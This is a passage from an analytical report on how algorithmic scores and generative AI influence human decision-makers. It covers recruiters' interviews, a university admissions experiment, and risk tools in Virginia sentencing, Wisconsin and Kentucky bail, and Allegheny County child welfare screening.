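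The participants interviewed in 2020 were more divided. One had paid for a sourcing tool himself when his employer refused to, while recruiters at another company resisted a chatbot that asked the same screening questions they did. The two samples are too small and too different to establish a trend. An employer can also require recruiters to use a tool without requiring them to follow it. But a recruiter saves little time if she rereads everything the software has read, so a demand for productivity discourages checking even when nobody forbids it.

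Some participants also thought they were losing skills, or never acquiring them. A recruiter in her first year worried that she could not do her job without ChatGPT. Another had it write screening questions about technologies she did not understand, and compared herself to someone reading from a prompter. If a candidate gives a fluent but wrong answer, she has little chance of noticing. Yet she also used ChatGPT to explain those technologies in plain language, and a colleague in the same study learned to write spreadsheet formulas from it. Surati and colleagues did not test anyone's skills, so the interviews cannot show whether ChatGPT harmed those skills more than it helped them.

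### What recruiters can and cannot report

Interviews can provide decent evidence of filtering because a recruiter knows whether she opened a file, whether her manager set a target and why she made an exception. She may still misremember or conceal these things. Embarrassing admissions are the most credible, since someone who wants to look conscientious has no reason to invent a habit of not checking.

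Recruiters cannot easily report whether a score persuaded them, because they would have to know what they would have thought of the applicant without seeing it. Surati and colleagues' interview guide includes a question about whether an AI output had ever changed the participant's impression of, for example, a candidate. A "yes" is informative, but a "no" may mean either that nothing changed or that the participant didn't notice. The ten recruiters interviewed for *Finding the Magic Sauce* (Lashkari and Cheng, 2023) tended to reflect on cognitive bias in hiring, but they would not necessarily notice it in their own judgements. In the French experiment, recruiters' stated trust was also a poor guide to their choices.

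Recruiters also have reasons to say that they decide for themselves. Employers and laws assign them that role, and some fear for their jobs. One participant wondered when she would stop being relevant. Surati and colleagues tried to make it easier for participants to admit relying on AI by treating this as normal in some questions, but that could also have led a few people to exaggerate their reliance. Three participants withheld details of their work, citing company policy.

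These interviews can't show how common a practice is. Surati and colleagues looked only for people who had used generative AI in hiring. They messaged 560 people on LinkedIn and interviewed 19 of them, plus three found through personal contacts and referrals. Li and colleagues had limited success reaching staff at the large companies that assess the most applicants.

Self-reports would be more useful if employers could compare them with the scores' measured effect. An employer that hid scores on randomly chosen vacancies could also ask each recruiter how much the scores had influenced her on the others. If recruiters who reported no influence chose more high-scoring candidates when they could see the scores, the employer would know not to rely on their self-reports.

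## Field evidence from admissions, courts and child welfare

Employers rarely randomize the scores recruiters see, and few release records of what recruiters did with them. Researchers have had more success with universities, courts and child welfare agencies. Professionals there also read about a person, see a score and make a decision that matters to that person.

### Two scores for one applicant

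Lee and colleagues worked with a highly selective US university that received 19,545 applications in its 2022 regular admissions round. Fewer applicants were submitting standardized test scores after the pandemic, and the university wanted another signal to help admissions officers decide where to focus. The researchers trained one model on a single earlier year of applications and another on two earlier years. Both models used grades, essays, activities and personal details to predict whether the university would admit an applicant.

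Officers saw a score from 1 to 10, where 10 meant the applicant was in the top tenth by predicted chance of admission. Deliberately giving a real applicant a score that is too low would be unethical. Lee and colleagues avoided this by choosing at random, for each application, which model's score the officers would see. Their models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. The officers did not know which model had produced the score.

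Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for this effect, called the algorithmic sensitivity, runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, so the effect could be zero.

The university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so even an increase of 1.1 percentage points would improve an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out officers simply following the score, but not a modest influence that would matter to applicants near the borderline.

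Admission rates also rose steadily with the displayed score, whichever model produced it. This is weak evidence that the scores influenced admissions officers, because the models were trained on the university's past decisions and so tended to give high scores to the kind of applicants officers already favoured.

### When the scores were far apart

In nearly half of the disagreements, the two scores differed by only one point, which an officer could sensibly ignore. Larger gaps are a better test, but the paper's breakdown by size of gap contains an apparent error. For applicants whom the first model scored higher, the reported effects have the opposite sign to the one the admission rates imply. For example, when that model's score was three points higher, the university admitted 5.3% of applicants if officers saw the higher score and 1.6% if they saw the lower one, but the reported effect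 is negative.

The table corrects those signs and combines the applicants whom either model scored higher. Unlike the printed effects, the corrected ones average to roughly the paper's overall estimate. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Gap between the scores | Applicants | Effect of showing the higher score (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
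| 1 | 6,375 | −0.5 | −1.6 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.3 | 0.0 to 2.5 |
| 3 | 2,213 | +2.4 | 1.0 to 3.8 |
| 4 | 1,156 | +0.4 | −1.7 to 2.5 |
| 5 | 462 | −4.3 | −7.2 to −1.4 |
| 6 | 164 | +1.2 | −2.9 to 5.3 |

If officers gave the score substantial weight, the effect should grow with the gap. Lee and colleagues found no such pattern, and the corrected figures do not show a consistent one either. The effect grows up to a gap of three points, then disappears and reverses at five, but the reversal is based on only 12 admissions.

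Still, the corrected figures are weaker evidence of no influence than the paper suggests. Across all gaps of two points or more, showing the higher score raised the admission rate from about 3.1% to 4.2%, an increase of 1.1 percentage points with an interval of 0.3 to 1.9. This grouping was not part of the paper's analysis, and a grouping chosen after seeing the results can make chance look like a pattern. The increase is a good reason to repeat the experiment with larger gaps.

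### What the admissions experiment did not vary

Every officer saw a score for every applicant, so the experiment tested whether which score they saw affected their decisions. It cannot show whether they would have decided differently without scores.

Lee and colleagues also cannot tell why the effect was so small. Officers may have given the scores little weight, or they may have relied on them but treated a difference of a point or two as meaningless. In the second case, they would be more likely to respond if a tool gave an applicant a 2 instead of a 9.

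The university applied no cut-off at any stage. Officers could use the score to decide which applications to read first, but people reviewed every application, and no applicant advanced or was rejected on the score alone. The result is therefore weak evidence about an employer that rejects everyone who scores below 6.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Cut-offs did matter in Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s to help sentence people convicted of nonviolent felonies. If a defendant's score fell below a cut-off, the sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative to prison or jail, but judges could disregard the recommendation.

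Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were similar except for the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Similarly, an applicant who scores 0.51 on a pymetrics test gets the opposite label from one who scores 0.49.

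Judges nevertheless followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative sentence. They were especially likely to be lenient with young defendants, whose age raised their risk scores. Using the scores increased young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The researchers estimated by simulation that full compliance would have increased it by 15 points.

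Judges may have understood the risk and still departed from the score for other reasons. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, whereas the score only predicted reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in the published version of the paper, also interpret the pattern as a sign that judges had other objectives. A recruiter may similarly pass over a high scorer because the team needs a skill that the software does not consider.

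The scores led judges to sentence high-scoring nonviolent offenders more harshly and low-scoring ones more leniently. These changes offset each other, so the overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not change. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

### Bail in Wisconsin and Kentucky

The same problem affects the interpretation of a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and colleagues studied a judge's first decision on whether to release someone after an arrest. The judge received a printout with the person's risk scores, a recommendation and the supporting information on age and criminal history only if the case number was even.

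In the preliminary data, the printout had little effect on how often the judge released people without requiring a cash payment. The judge did so in 74.4% of cases with the printout (705 of 948) and 74.8% without it (705 of 943), and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +4 percentage points. Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the printout still changed some decisions, making them more lenient for women and stricter for men whom the tool rated as risky.

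The influence of recommendations was easier to see in Kentucky because every recommendation there was for leniency. Judges were already receiving each defendant's risk level before June 2011, when a new law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, who made up about 90% of cases. Judges received no recommendation for high-risk defendants. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used the change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it.

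Judges set no money bail about 50% more often for low- and moderate-risk defendants after the change. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so part of this increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored it. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

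The recommendation mattered even when it gave judges almost no new information. Among people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, the rate of lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright suggests that judges worried less about blame because they could say they had followed the legislature's advice if someone they released was arrested again. The results fit this explanation, though they do not measure judges' motives directly.

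In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that Black defendants gained less from a lenient recommendation than white defendants with identical risk scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation. An employer could have the same problem if recruiters at one office follow a tool closely and recruiters at another, with a different mix of applicants, often overrule it.

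### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study how professionals respond to wrong scores. Workers at the county's hotline decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 and labelled some of the most serious cases "mandatory" investigations, though a worker could still decline to investigate if a supervisor agreed.

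The software wrongly read parts of some families' records as zero, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) later compared these scores with those the model would have produced from the correct data. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those given it by mistake.

Child welfare workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. After investigation, the families with underestimated scores were also much more likely to receive services, which supports the workers' choices.

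These results show that the workers used other information, but not that the wrong scores had no influence. Nobody knows how many of the wrongly labelled cases the workers would have investigated without the label. If they would have investigated 45% of them, the label still caused unnecessary investigations. After the tool came into use, workers investigated more of the cases it rated as high risk and fewer of those it rated lower, although the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

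The fault was also unusually easy to work around, because workers could listen to the call and look up the correct records themselves. A recruiter can likewise check the CV and see that the software missed a degree. But if the software reads the CV correctly and gives too much weight to an employment gap, she can't find the error that way, because the file doesn't show what the right weight is.

Scores can also influence professionals without pulling their judgement towards the number. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment with a child protection tool. Notes from workers' discussions suggest that the algorithm shifted their attention to information that complemented the algorithm's own. A recruiter who saw a low score might likewise look more closely at what the software could not assess.

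### How recruiting differs

Nobody has tested one tool across all these settings, so any prediction about recruiters is an inference from differences in the work.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think hotline workers caught errors partly because they had time to inspect the records. Kentucky judges made bail decisions in phone calls of a few minutes, according to slides by Albright, and their decisions changed substantially. A recruiter with 2,000 applications for one vacancy probably works more like the judges, so she should be more open to influence. The admissions officers are a partial counterexample, since they were also short of time.

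The hotline workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well. The question is at least as pressing for recruiters who have never screened applicants without software and may not know what to look for when a score seems odd. Experienced recruiters should be harder to influence, but experiments with recruiters give conflicting results.

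A recruiter who wants to avoid blame has a reason to follow low scores. If she interviews a low-scoring applicant and the interview goes badly, the hiring manager may ask why she ignored the software, but nobody is likely to find out if she rejects a low-scoring applicant who was good. Kentucky's judges may have welcomed a recommendation to be lenient for a similar reason. High scores protect a recruiter less, because the hiring manager will meet the applicant and can disagree.

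A judge may hear that someone she released has been arrested again, and the hotline's investigations show whether a family needed help. Recruiters get later and less complete feedback on their decisions, so they could be slower than Virginia's judges to lose interest in a tool that does not help them.

Numerical scores had little measurable effect at the university, which used no cut-off, but clear effects in Virginia and Kentucky, where a cut-off turned the score into a recommendation. The settings differ in too many other ways to prove that the recommendations caused the difference, but the situation of recruiters who see "do not recommend" is closer to that of the judges than to that of the admissions officers.

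Unlike these professionals, a recruiter can also leave a case undecided. The judges had to rule on every defendant, the hotline workers had to answer every report, and the university reviewed every application. These studies therefore mainly measure how much a score persuades someone who is already reviewing a case. In a large applicant pool, a low score can also keep a recruiter from opening the file, so its total effect on an applicant could be greater than in any of these settings, even if recruiters were no easier to persuade.
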